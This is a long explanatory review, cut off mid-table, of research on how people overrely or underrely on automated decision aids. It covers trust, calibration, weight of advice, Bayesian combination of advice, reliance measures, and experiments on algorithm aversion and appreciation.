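# Trusting a machine's recommendation too much or too little: evidence on automated decision aids

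## Decision aids and the two ways of misjudging their advice

A decision aid is a system that gives a recommendation to a person who makes the final choice. Examples include a satnav and software that warns a pharmacist when two drugs do not mix. The machine is meant to handle data quickly and consistently while the person catches its mistakes. This only works if the person can tell good advice from bad, and people sometimes follow recommendations they should reject or reject ones they should follow.

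The advice can take several forms. Some aids give an alert that something needs attention, such as the chime when a car drifts out of its lane. Others name one option, as a satnav does when it picks a route, or give a figure, such as a property website's estimate of a house's sale price. A hotel site that puts its "recommended" rooms at the top gives a ranked list. A less familiar form is a set of weights. A phone comparison site might suggest that price should count for half of the total score, battery life for 30% and the camera for 20%, and leave the buyer to score the phones. A rule for how much each criterion counts when comparing options is called a *weighting strategy*.

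In American medicine, the form of the advice can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software as a medical device. The FDA's examples of software that supports a clinician's decision without directing it include drug-interaction alerts and prioritised lists of treatments, according to CITI Program, a provider of research training. Under the agency's 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation did not qualify as this kind of support, so developers had to offer a list to avoid regulation. The FDA relaxed the rule in January 2026, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). It will now tolerate a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The old rule was based on the assumption that a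 list leaves a doctor freer than a single answer does, which experiments can test.

### Trust, reliance and confidence

*Trust* is the belief or attitude that the aid will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on a recommendation. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on people and automated systems, Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs about the system influence trust, trust influences the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system despite having little trust in it.

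*Confidence* is a person's stated probability or rating that a given answer is right. A doctor might distrust a diagnostic program but follow it because the hospital requires it, and feel 60% sure of the resulting diagnosis. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Someone who gives 100 answers at 90% confidence is well calibrated if about 90 are correct. Lee and See also use "calibration" for the match between trust and what a system can do, and they call the two kinds of mismatch "overtrust" and "distrust". These two forms of calibration are separate skills, so a person can judge an aid's abilities accurately and still be badly overconfident in their own answers.

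### Four outcomes

*Overreliance* means accepting a wrong recommendation, or giving advice more weight than its accuracy warrants. *Underreliance* means rejecting a right recommendation, or giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. A recommendation can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes.

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a person must choose between two options, one of them right. Working alone, the person would choose correctly in 70 cases. A decision aid recommends the right option in 80. After seeing the aid's advice, the person accepts 68 of the 80 right recommendations and 9 of the 20 wrong ones.

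| | Aid is right (80 cases) | Aid is wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 68 (right answer) | 9 (overreliance) |
| Person rejects | 12 (underreliance) | 11 (right answer) |

With only two options, a person who rejects a wrong recommendation chooses the right answer, so the final score is 68 + 11 = 79. (With three or more options, they could reject it and still choose a wrong answer.) The person did better than they would have alone and slightly worse than the aid would have. They made both errors, accepting 45% of the wrong recommendations and rejecting 15% of the right ones.

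The acceptance rate of 77% doesn't show this. A person with that rate would score 97 if all 77 accepted recommendations were right, but only 57 if they included all 20 wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis criticize two common measures, the share of cases in which people agree with the aid and the share in which they switch to its answer, because neither takes account of whether the advice was correct.

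The number of wrong recommendations a person accepts does not by itself show that they gave the aid too much weight. Had the person in the example accepted every recommendation, they would have accepted 20 wrong ones instead of 9, which counts as more overreliance under the definition, yet they would have scored 80 instead of 79. They were not good enough at spotting the aid's mistakes to gain from trying. Lee and See allow for this when they note that it may be appropriate to rely on imperfect automation even though some outcomes will be wrong.

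The table leaves out what the person thought before seeing the advice. If the person and the aid agreed from the start, accepting the advice is little evidence that it had any influence. Raees and Papangelis therefore set out eight combinations, according to whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were each right or wrong. Suppose the person in the example would have been right alone in 56 of the 80 cases where the aid was right, and in 14 of the 20 where it was wrong. The advice then raised the number of right answers from 56 to 68 in the first group and reduced it from 14 to 11 in the second, a net gain of nine. In at least three cases in the second group, the person changed a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice, which is called *negative consultation*. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians using a computerised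 diagnostic system dropped their own correct decision for the system's wrong one in 6% of cases.

When the advice is a number, people can accept it in part. Researchers measure this with the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Some of that movement may have nothing to do with the aid's merits. It may come from *anchoring*, the pull of a figure or position seen first on a later judgment, whether or not it is informative. A number on a screen can have this effect regardless of its source.

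### How the research developed

The oldest studies compared the accuracy of experts and formulas and did not examine how people react to advice. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons in which both had predicted outcomes such as parole violations or college grades for the same cases. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the formula did at least as well as the expert in every one. Their own later count covered 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the expert was more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. The formulas did this well even though the experts had more information in most of these studies.

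Grove and Meehl rejected the reply that professionals can simply use both an equation and their own judgment. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school must still admit or reject the applicant. A decision aid helps or does harm in cases like this, when it disagrees with the people using it.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, accepts the finding but limits it to cases where the question has a small set of possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and performance is scored on averages. Recht argues that a good statistical rule wins almost by definition under these conditions, since it is whatever does best on average. Meehl's own example of what a formula can miss is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg, so anyone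 who overrules the formula that week is right to do so. Meehl granted that clinicians might notice such things, but wanted someone to check how often their hunches came true. His comparisons show how much people could gain from a good formula's advice, but cannot show what they do when they receive it.

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied operators' trust in automation using a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave its controllers on automatic or work them by hand, and the experimenters introduced faults. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), which Moray supervised, describes four such experiments. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own ability to run the plant manually. Their choice of control depended on how the two ratings compared. High self-confidence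 and low trust went with manual control, while low self-confidence and high trust went with automatic control. A statistical model that followed both ratings over time, and allowed for each operator's standing bias, explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the automation.

In these experiments, most of the loss of trust came immediately after a fault, but the effect lasted for several trials. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators switched to manual control when faults disabled the automation. When disturbances interfered with their manual control, very few switched to automation, and most continued by hand even to the point of catastrophic failure. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people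 had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

This applies less directly to decision aids, because the pasteurisation controllers acted rather than advised. An operator who switched one off could no longer watch it work, which Lee and See suggest is one reason trust did not fully recover when the automation improved. A person who ignores a recommendation has still seen it, so distrust of an aid should be easier to correct, at least where the person later learns whether the recommendation was right.

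In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the two errors the names that engineers still use. *Misuse* is relying too much on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation, which they attributed commonly to false alarms. Designers make false alarms more likely when they don't account for how rare the danger is. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm catches every such case but also goes off in 1% of the harmless ones, there will be about ten false alarms for each real danger. An operator who learns to ignore that alarm is making an error that the designer helped cause. Parasuraman and Riley used the term *abuse* for designers and managers automating a job without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people still working in it.

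Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking other available evidence. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is following a wrong directive without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid failed to flag it. Omission errors fit the four outcomes if the aid's silence is treated as a recommendation to do nothing. They are easy to overlook because there is no message on the screen to doubt. Low trust did not prevent commission errors, since participants in Skitka's simulated flight task underestimated the aid's reliability but still followed many of its wrong directives. Cockpit systems prompted this research, but the problem persists with newer technology. *The unintended negative consequences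 of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias when working with a large language model.

From 2015, judgment researchers focused on the source of the advice. *Algorithm aversion* means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, and *algorithm appreciation* means giving it more weight for the same reason. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperformed the human alternative. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference in numerical estimates. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) recounts later work finding that the direction depends on the task, with people responding differently for objective and subjective tasks. Aversion is also often stronger among experts in the field,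 according to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025).

Algorithm aversion and appreciation describe whether people give advice less or more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a human, whereas underreliance and overreliance describe whether they give it less or more weight than it deserves. Suppose a piece of advice deserves a weight of 0.6, and people give it 0.3 when they think a human wrote it and 0.4 when they think an algorithm did. They show algorithm appreciation but still underrely on the algorithm.

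### Kinds of evidence

Most of what researchers know about reliance comes from experiments. Experimenters know which recommendations are wrong and can randomly assign who sees them, so they can attribute changes in people's answers to the advice. But the experiments often lack realism. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants and 7 only simulated the AI. Experiments with professionals can be unrealistic too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, discusses a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. This is an alarming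 sign of what advice can do to experts, but the figures cannot be applied to a working clinic because the product did not exist and the experimenters chose its error rate.

Reviews pool experiments that measure reliance in different ways. Of the papers Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten judged reliance only from the advice and the person's final answer, while ten others also considered the person's first answer. Rates of "overreliance" from different papers may therefore not measure the same thing.

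Surveys reach people who use these systems in their jobs, but they record opinions rather than behaviour. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, notes that earlier surveys of personnel staff do not show how they interact with the software at work. Usage records capture behaviour, often on a large scale, but they seldom include what the user would have chosen unaided, and the right answer may never be known. For example, a firm that turns an applicant down does not find out how well that applicant would have done.

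Accident investigations provide the most detailed evidence, but their sample is the most skewed. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Investigators can reconstruct how that crew came to rely on a faulty system, but they don't know how often other crews checked their instruments just as little and arrived safely.

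## How much weight a recommendation deserves

A researcher has to know how much weight an aid's advice deserves before saying that someone relies on it too much or too little. When the advice is a number, the right weight makes the final estimate as accurate as possible on average. When the advice is about which option to choose, the right weight depends on the probability that each option is correct. Neither standard applies to matters of taste, which have no right answer.

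### Combining two figures

The weight of advice has a simple formula:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A person who first says 60, sees advice of 80 and settles on 66 has moved 6 of a possible 20, which is a weight of 0.3. Whether that is too little depends on how accurate the person and the aid are. Suppose both are unbiased, so that their errors average out to zero over many cases, and independent, so that one's error gives no clue to the other's. The person's errors have a spread (standard deviation) of 10 and the aid's have a spread of 5. If the final estimate puts a weight of w on the aid and 1 − w on the person, its average squared error is

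(1 − w)² × 10² + w² × 5²

Raising w, the aid's weight, removes some of the person's error and adds some of the aid's. The total error is smallest where the two effects balance, at 100 × (1 − w) = 25 × w, which gives w = 0.8. In general, the best weight for the aid is the person's squared spread divided by the sum of the two squared spreads. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, credits the first general models of this kind, published in the late 1960s, to Reid and to Bates and Granger.

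With a weight of 0.8, the combined estimate has a spread of about 4.5, smaller than that of either source alone. With a weight of 0.3, the spread is about 7.2, which is still better than the person's unaided 10, so improving on unaided performance is only weak evidence that someone used the advice well. Copying the aid outright is overreliance by the formula, but it gives a spread of 5, so it adds far less error than the underreliance of the person who moved from 60 to 66.

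The formula also works backwards, from the weight a person gave the aid to the accuracy they seem to have assumed it had. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that a weight of w corresponds to treating the aid as w / (1 − w) times as precise as one's own starting view, where *precision* is one divided by the squared spread. A weight of 0.3 gives a ratio of about 0.43, so the person in the example acts as if the aid's errors had a spread of about 15, three times the true figure.

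Studies of advice often use a weight of 0.5, which means moving halfway towards the advice, as the standard. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, call this rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent. Across 129 datasets, they found that people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. But moving halfway is best only when the adviser and the person are equally accurate, so moving 37% of the way could be too little if the adviser is good or too much if the adviser is bad.

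In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) built artificial advisers so that they could calculate how much weight the advice deserved. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an adviser's answer and its stated confidence, and then answered again. For each trial, a Bayesian model calculated the best final answer given everything the participant could have known by then. In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers were on average about as accurate as the participants, so participants should have given the advice an average weight of about 0.5, but they gave it 0.36. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and people working with it raised their accuracy by 16 points but still finished 6 points below the adviser and 12 below the model. The errors persisted in a second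 experiment that told participants beforehand how accurate they and the adviser were, so ignorance of the adviser's quality cannot be the whole explanation.

Outside the laboratory, people have to estimate the two spreads, and their estimates contain errors. Economic forecasters have long known that theoretically optimal weights often do worse in practice than a plain average. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) discusses this finding, which is usually called the "forecast combination puzzle". Someone who has no idea whether they or the aid is better therefore has good reason to average the two answers. In the example, this would give a spread of about 5.6, much smaller than the person's own 10.

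### When the errors overlap

Independence is a strong assumption, since a person and an aid often work from the same data. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the spreads are still 10 and 5, the best weight on the aid becomes

(100 − 0.5 × 10 × 5) / (100 + 25 − 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 5) = 75 / 75 = 1

The person should adopt the aid's figure and ignore their own. With these numbers, the person's estimate is equivalent to the aid's estimate plus unrelated noise, so mixing it in can only make the result worse. At a correlation of 0.8, the best weight on the aid's figure is 1.33, so a person who said 60 and then saw 80 should answer about 87. The best answer is higher than both estimates because such a person tends to make the same mistakes as the aid, only bigger. If their figure is well below the aid's, both are probably too low.

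Even a poor second opinion is worth having if its errors tend to run in the opposite direction from the first's. In a worked example from The Economics Network, a teaching resource for economists, two forecasts have average squared errors of 2 and 12, and when one is too high, the other tends to be too low. The best combination gives the worse forecast a quarter of the weight and reduces the average squared error to 0.77.

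People may not notice when an aid's advice rests partly on facts they have already used. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats such advice as entirely new evidence. It splits the aid's effect into the value its new information would have to someone who used it perfectly and a penalty for using it imperfectly. When the penalty is larger, an informative aid makes the person's decisions worse.

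In a model by Amin and colleagues, even someone who double-counts shared information benefits from an aid as long as less than half of the aid's information duplicates their own. Above one half, a weak aid does harm, and the greater the overlap, the more precise the aid has to be before it helps. Suppose a person's own information is as precise as their background knowledge, an aid is half as precise as either, and three quarters of the aid's information duplicates the person's own. Perfect use of the advice would reduce the average squared error from 0.50 to about 0.49, but double-counting raises it to 0.52. These results describe an idealised person, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real work to future research.

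### Choosing between two options

When a person is choosing between options, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each option is right after the aid's advice. Suppose a person thinks A is 70% likely to be right and B 30%, and an aid that is right 80% of the time recommends B. The aid had a 20% chance of recommending B if A is right and an 80% chance if B is right.

- A is right and the aid says B: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
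- B is right and the aid says B: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

The probability of A is now 0.14 out of 0.38, or about 37%, so the person should switch to B. If they had been 90% sure, with good reason, the two products would have been 0.18 and 0.08. A would still have been about 69% likely, and they should have kept it. In a simple case like this, the person should follow their own judgment or the aid's, whichever is more likely to be right.

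This means that a person can underrely on an aid without distrusting it at all. Someone who says 90% but is right only 70% of the time will work out a probability of 69% for A and keep it, when the true probability is 37%. In every 100 such cases they will disagree with the aid about 38 times. By standing firm they will be right in 14 of those, whereas switching would have made them right in 24. (How common such overconfidence is among users of decision aids is a question for experiments that measure confidence.)

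The calculation also assumes that, for a given true answer, the person and the aid make mistakes independently. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) adopts this assumption and describes similar ones as common in research on people working with AI. If it holds, agreement is strong evidence. When the aid in the example also says A, the person's 70% rises to about 90%. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one patient in 1,000, where a doctor and an aid each detect 70% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One flag puts the chance of disease at 6.5%, and a second, independent flag raises it to 83.1%.

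Agreement between the person and the aid is weaker evidence if the same misleading cases fool both. If their errors are independent, the person, who is right 70% of the time, and the aid, which is right 80% of the time, are both wrong in 6 cases out of 100. If they were both wrong in 16, their agreement would raise the probability of A only from 70% to about 80%. Disagreement would be a stronger reason to switch to the aid's answer, because the person would be right in only 4 of the 18 cases where the two differed.

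It can also be better to act on the less likely outcome when ignoring it would do more harm. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, use the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella, where being without one in the rain loses 100 points and carrying one on a dry day loses 50. Taking the umbrella is then the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above one in three. A person who obeys a rain warning that is probably false may therefore be acting sensibly, even though a simple count would treat the decision as overreliance whenever the day stayed dry.

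### Relying too often, or in the wrong cases

An aid that is right 80% of the time overall may be right 95% of the time on some kinds of cases and 50% on others. A person who can tell these kinds apart can do better than one who knows only the aid's average accuracy.

The usual measures of reliance do not account for what the person knew when deciding. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for instance, follows the common practice of sorting disagreements by whether the person or the machine turned out to be right, which the person did not know at the time. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any definition of appropriate reliance has to allow for the limited information available at the time of the decision.

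In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual definition produces a contradiction. When people with an aid do better than people alone but worse than the aid alone, they seem to have followed it too little. Yet in several such experiments, researchers traced most of the lost accuracy to people accepting wrong advice, which suggests they followed it too much.

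They solve this by measuring two things separately. The first is the *reliance level*, which is how often the person goes with the aid when the two disagree. The person overrelies if this level is higher than that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two recommendations, and underrelies if it is lower. The second is whether the person follows the aid in the right cases.

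Suppose a clerk uses a decision aid to judge whether 100 insurance claims are valid. Alone, the clerk would be right on 70 claims, and the aid is right on 80. They agree on 62 claims and are right on 56 of those. They disagree on the other 38, and the aid is right on 24 of them. Of the disagreements, 20 concern typed forms, and the aid is right on 18 of these. The other 18 concern handwritten forms, which the aid reads badly, and it is right on only 6. The clerk follows the aid in 23 of the disagreements, and the aid is right in 17 of those.

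| Rule | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 70 |
| Always follow the aid | 80 |
| What the clerk actually does, following the aid in 23 disagreements | 81 |
| Follow the aid in the best 23 disagreements (all the typed forms and 3 handwritten ones) | 85 |
| Follow the aid on typed forms only | 86 |

Guo and colleagues call the 80 the *rational baseline*, the higher of the two scores from always following the person or always following the aid. The 86 is the *rational benchmark*, the best score possible by choosing between the two case by case. Combining the clerk and the aid could therefore have added six points, but the clerk gained only one. One of the missing five was *reliance loss*, because the clerk followed the aid 23 times when 20 would have been best. The other four were *discrimination loss*, because the clerk often followed it on the wrong forms. A warning to trust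 the aid less could recover at most one point, while teaching the clerk to look out for handwriting could recover four.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on it more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by consulting them. Such an experiment can hardly show people and AI together doing better than the AI alone, however well people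 use the advice. In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the right level of reliance, but were slightly worse at telling when to follow it.

The benchmark is harder to calculate from real data than in the clerk's case. If almost every case is unique, an ideal decision-maker fitted to the data in effect knows the answers, and real people look worse at discriminating than they are. Guo and colleagues use this version of the benchmark for their main results, though they report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases. When a person picks the wrong cases, the framework also does not show whether they misjudged the aid or themselves. It covers only a choice between two recommendations, so it does not fit someone who can settle on 66 after seeing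 60 and 80.

The 2025 paper by Guo and colleagues removes this last restriction. It measures how much an ideal decision-maker's score would rise if they had some piece of information in addition to the decisions people already made. A large rise means that people have not yet used that information. The method works for numerical answers, and it can compare aids across many ways of scoring when the right one is unclear. In data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total value of the available information. The decisions of people who had seen those predictions contained only about 30%, so people did not use much of the information the AI provided.

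The paper also tested the idea on 421 people who estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. Two AIs were about equally accurate, but one used two facts about each house that the experimenters had disguised so that participants could not interpret them. This AI had more to add to human judgment, and it reduced people's average error slightly more, by 6.24 percentage points against 5.96 for the other. The gap was wider, at 6.94 against 5.31, when the screen also highlighted where the AI had something to add. The experimenters built the difference between the two AIs into the design, so this is a proof of concept and gives little evidence of how often real aids have information that their users lack.

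### Flaws in the measures

When people estimate a number, as when they choose between options, their final answer may be close to the aid's only because their first answer already was. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), a study of how people use a model's predictions, used the weight of advice as a measure for this reason.

The weight of advice can't be calculated when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula divides by zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of advice-taking by patients with schizophrenia, had to drop 2.33% of answers for this reason. When the first estimate and the advice are close but not equal, a small revision can produce an extreme weight. A person who first estimates 79, sees advice of 80 and ends on 82 gets a weight of 3.

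Values above 1 mean that the person went past the advice, and values below 0 mean that they moved away from it. Researchers often clip these to 1 and 0, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stuck on Suggestions* that this can distort the average. Suppose two people start at 60 and see advice of 80, and one moves to 70 while the other moves to 50. Their weights are 0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero. Clipping raises the average to 0.25 because it counts the second person as not having moved. Clipping would also turn a weight of 1.33 into 1 in the rare case where 1.33 was the best response. Another version of the measure uses absolute distances and so always falls between 0 and 1, but Rosbach and colleagues note that it does not show whether people moved towards the advice or away from it.

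Studies differ in which trials they exclude and how they adjust outlying answers, which makes their averages harder to compare. Zonca and colleagues left out trials in which the person's and the adviser's answers were less than 5 degrees apart. They also discarded final answers that fell more than 10 degrees outside the range between the two, and counted smaller overshoots as a weight of 0 or 1.

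An average can also hide differences between individuals. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites Soll and Larrick's point that a typical mean weight of 0.3 may come from a mixture of strategies. Ten people who each move 30% of the way toward the advice have the same average weight as seven who ignore it and three who copy it. If errors are independent and have the spreads of 10 and 5 used earlier, the typical error is about 7.2 for the first group and 8.8 for the second.

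### Choices without a right answer

Many recommendations, such as which flat to rent or which restaurant to try, have no correct answer to compare the choice with, so none of the standards above applies. Even the 2025 method of Guo and colleagues, which allows for doubt about how to score an answer, needs an outcome to score it against.

Bailey and colleagues describe two opposing views of how much weight people should give advice on matters of opinion. One is that advice deserves more weight, because other people's opinions may be the best guide available. The other is that it deserves less, because advice cannot make an answer more accurate if no answer is correct. They found that people took more advice on subjective or uncertain questions than on objective ones, but only when the adviser was described neutrally. The subjective or uncertain questions included stock forecasts, which eventually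 prove right or wrong, as well as ratings of services, so the finding is not purely about taste.

One way to identify overreliance is to assign the recommendation at random. Suppose a website shows renters two flats and tosses a coin to decide which one to label "recommended". The label then contains no information about the flats and deserves no weight. If 65% of renters choose the first flat when it has the label and 45% choose it when the second flat has the label, the label has shifted the choice by 20 percentage points, which counts as overreliance whichever flat is better.

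For a recommendation to deserve no weight, a coin flip has to decide which option the site recommends. *Belief Revision and Delusions* also used random advice, but drew it from estimates that real people had made. That advice is as accurate, on average, as the estimates it is drawn from, so it deserves some weight.

The renters do not know about the coin. If they believe the site has compared thousands of flats, it is reasonable for them to take its label seriously. The experiment shows that an empty label can change what people choose, which matters to anyone worried that such sites might steer them, but it does not show that the renters reasoned badly.

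It also doesn't show how much the renters lost. A renter who likes both flats equally loses nothing by following the label. An experimenter can estimate the loss better by asking renters to rank the flats before the label appears. If a renter switches from their first choice to their second because of the label, the loss may be trivial. If they switch to a flat that is more expensive, smaller and further from work, and those are the only things they care about, they have made a mistake by their own standards.

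This check fails when the aid recommends the standards themselves. For example, a rental site might suggest that rent count for half of the score. A renter who accepts this will choose in line with it, whatever they thought before, so the experimenter has to compare that choice with one made using different weights, such as the renter's own earlier weights or equal weights for every criterion.

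## Experiments on numerical estimates: the person's figure against the machine's

In the standard experiment on numerical advice, a participant estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate of it, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call this a *judge–advisor system*, with the participant as the judge. Researchers use the two answers to calculate the weight of advice, which is how much of the gap between the first answer and the adviser's estimate the participant closed. To test for algorithm aversion or appreciation, they show everyone the same number but tell some participants that it came from people and others that it came from an algorithm. Any difference in weight between the groups therefore comes from how participants interpret the label.

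### How far people move towards advice

The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues covers 53 articles and 17,296 participants, who moved an average of 39% of the way towards the advice. The true figure may be lower. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with smaller shifts were missing from the literature, and researchers often record a move away from the advice as 0, which raises the average. Results varied widely, and more than half of the variation was between conditions within the same study.

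Among adults, age, gender and how individualistic their culture was made no detectable difference to how far people moved toward the adviser's estimate. The kind of question made a large difference when the adviser was described neutrally. People then moved 35% of the way on objective questions and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones.

Psychologists use the term *egocentric discounting* for giving advice less weight than it deserves and one's own estimate more. They disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate and not for the adviser's. *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) offers a test of this explanation. In it, 118 Berkeley students answered multiple-choice questions by saying how likely each option was to be right. They then saw an answer from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, and could revise their probabilities. Some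 students, chosen at random, also saw a written justification for the answer. If missing reasons caused the discounting, the justification should have led students to give the advice more weight. It had no significant effect on the average weight, though it did help students tell right answers from wrong ones. With or without it, they gave the advice less than half the weight it deserved.

Another explanation is that people anchor on their own figure. Anchoring would keep everyone close to their first answer, but it cannot explain why the same number moves people further under one label than another. A third is that people overrate their own accuracy. They often do, but participants in Zonca and colleagues' study kept discounting advice after the experimenters told them how accurate they and the adviser were.

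*Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, argues that discounting advice is a sensible habit and not simply a failure to combine estimates well, because advice may be deliberately misleading, carelessly prepared or misunderstood. In its computer simulations, discounting evolved whenever any of these dangers was present. A person who brings this habit into a laboratory, where the adviser is honest and competent, will give good advice too little weight. This account is compatible with the others and implies that people should discount a machine's advice more heavily if they suspect the machine serves someone else's interests.

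### Watching a model make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, made participants choose outright between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, rather than measuring the weight of advice, and paid them for the accuracy of the forecasts they chose. The five studies had 2,367 participants. In three, participants played a business school admissions officer and used facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how each had ranked among their classmates on a measure of success. In the other two, participants ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and the number of major airports. The model used the same facts as the participants.

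The first study had 361 participants in four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the results. A third made forecasts and saw the model's as well, and the fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The choice covered all ten, so nobody could use the model's forecasts for some applicants and their own for others.

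Relying on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own forecasts, and in the airline task their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Seeing a human make larger errors did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human. Of the participants who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better. Even those participants were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four studies this difference could have been due to chance.

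The effect was stronger in the first study than in the airline studies. In the larger airline study, most participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast chose it, even after seeing its errors. The share was 63% among those who had not seen it perform and 55% among those who had.

People's beliefs about accuracy help explain the result. The table shows the share of forecasts that people in the first study expected to fall within 5 percentiles of the truth. The bottom row is calculated from the average payments.

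| What participants had seen | Expected from the model | Expected from themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither perform | 47% | 37% |
| The model only | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual share* | *about 18%* | *about 14%* |

Watching the model perform brought people's opinion of it closer to the truth, but they still rated themselves much too highly, so their more realistic view of the model led them to a worse choice. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw both perform still expected the model to do slightly better and were among the least likely to choose it. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

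Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants in every condition thought the model was more likely than a human to produce a perfect forecast, which counts against the idea that people choose a human in the hope of getting one. Participants did believe that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which may have made human errors seem more forgivable.

In the last study, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Seeing the model err had the same effect, so attachment to one's own judgment cannot fully explain the effect. But the experiments do not show how people respond when a model and a human make the same mistake, because the model's errors were consistently smaller.

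### The same number under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the standard design. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound below the true weight. Some read that this estimate was the average of past participants' estimates, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm. Participants then gave a final answer, and they entered a draw for $10 if it was accurate.

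They gave the number more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and the same thing happened in other tasks:

| Task | Weight with human label | Weight with algorithm label |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Pop songs' positions in the coming week's chart | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How someone would rate a possible date | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The photograph again, with "another participant" as the human adviser | 0.35 | 0.50 |

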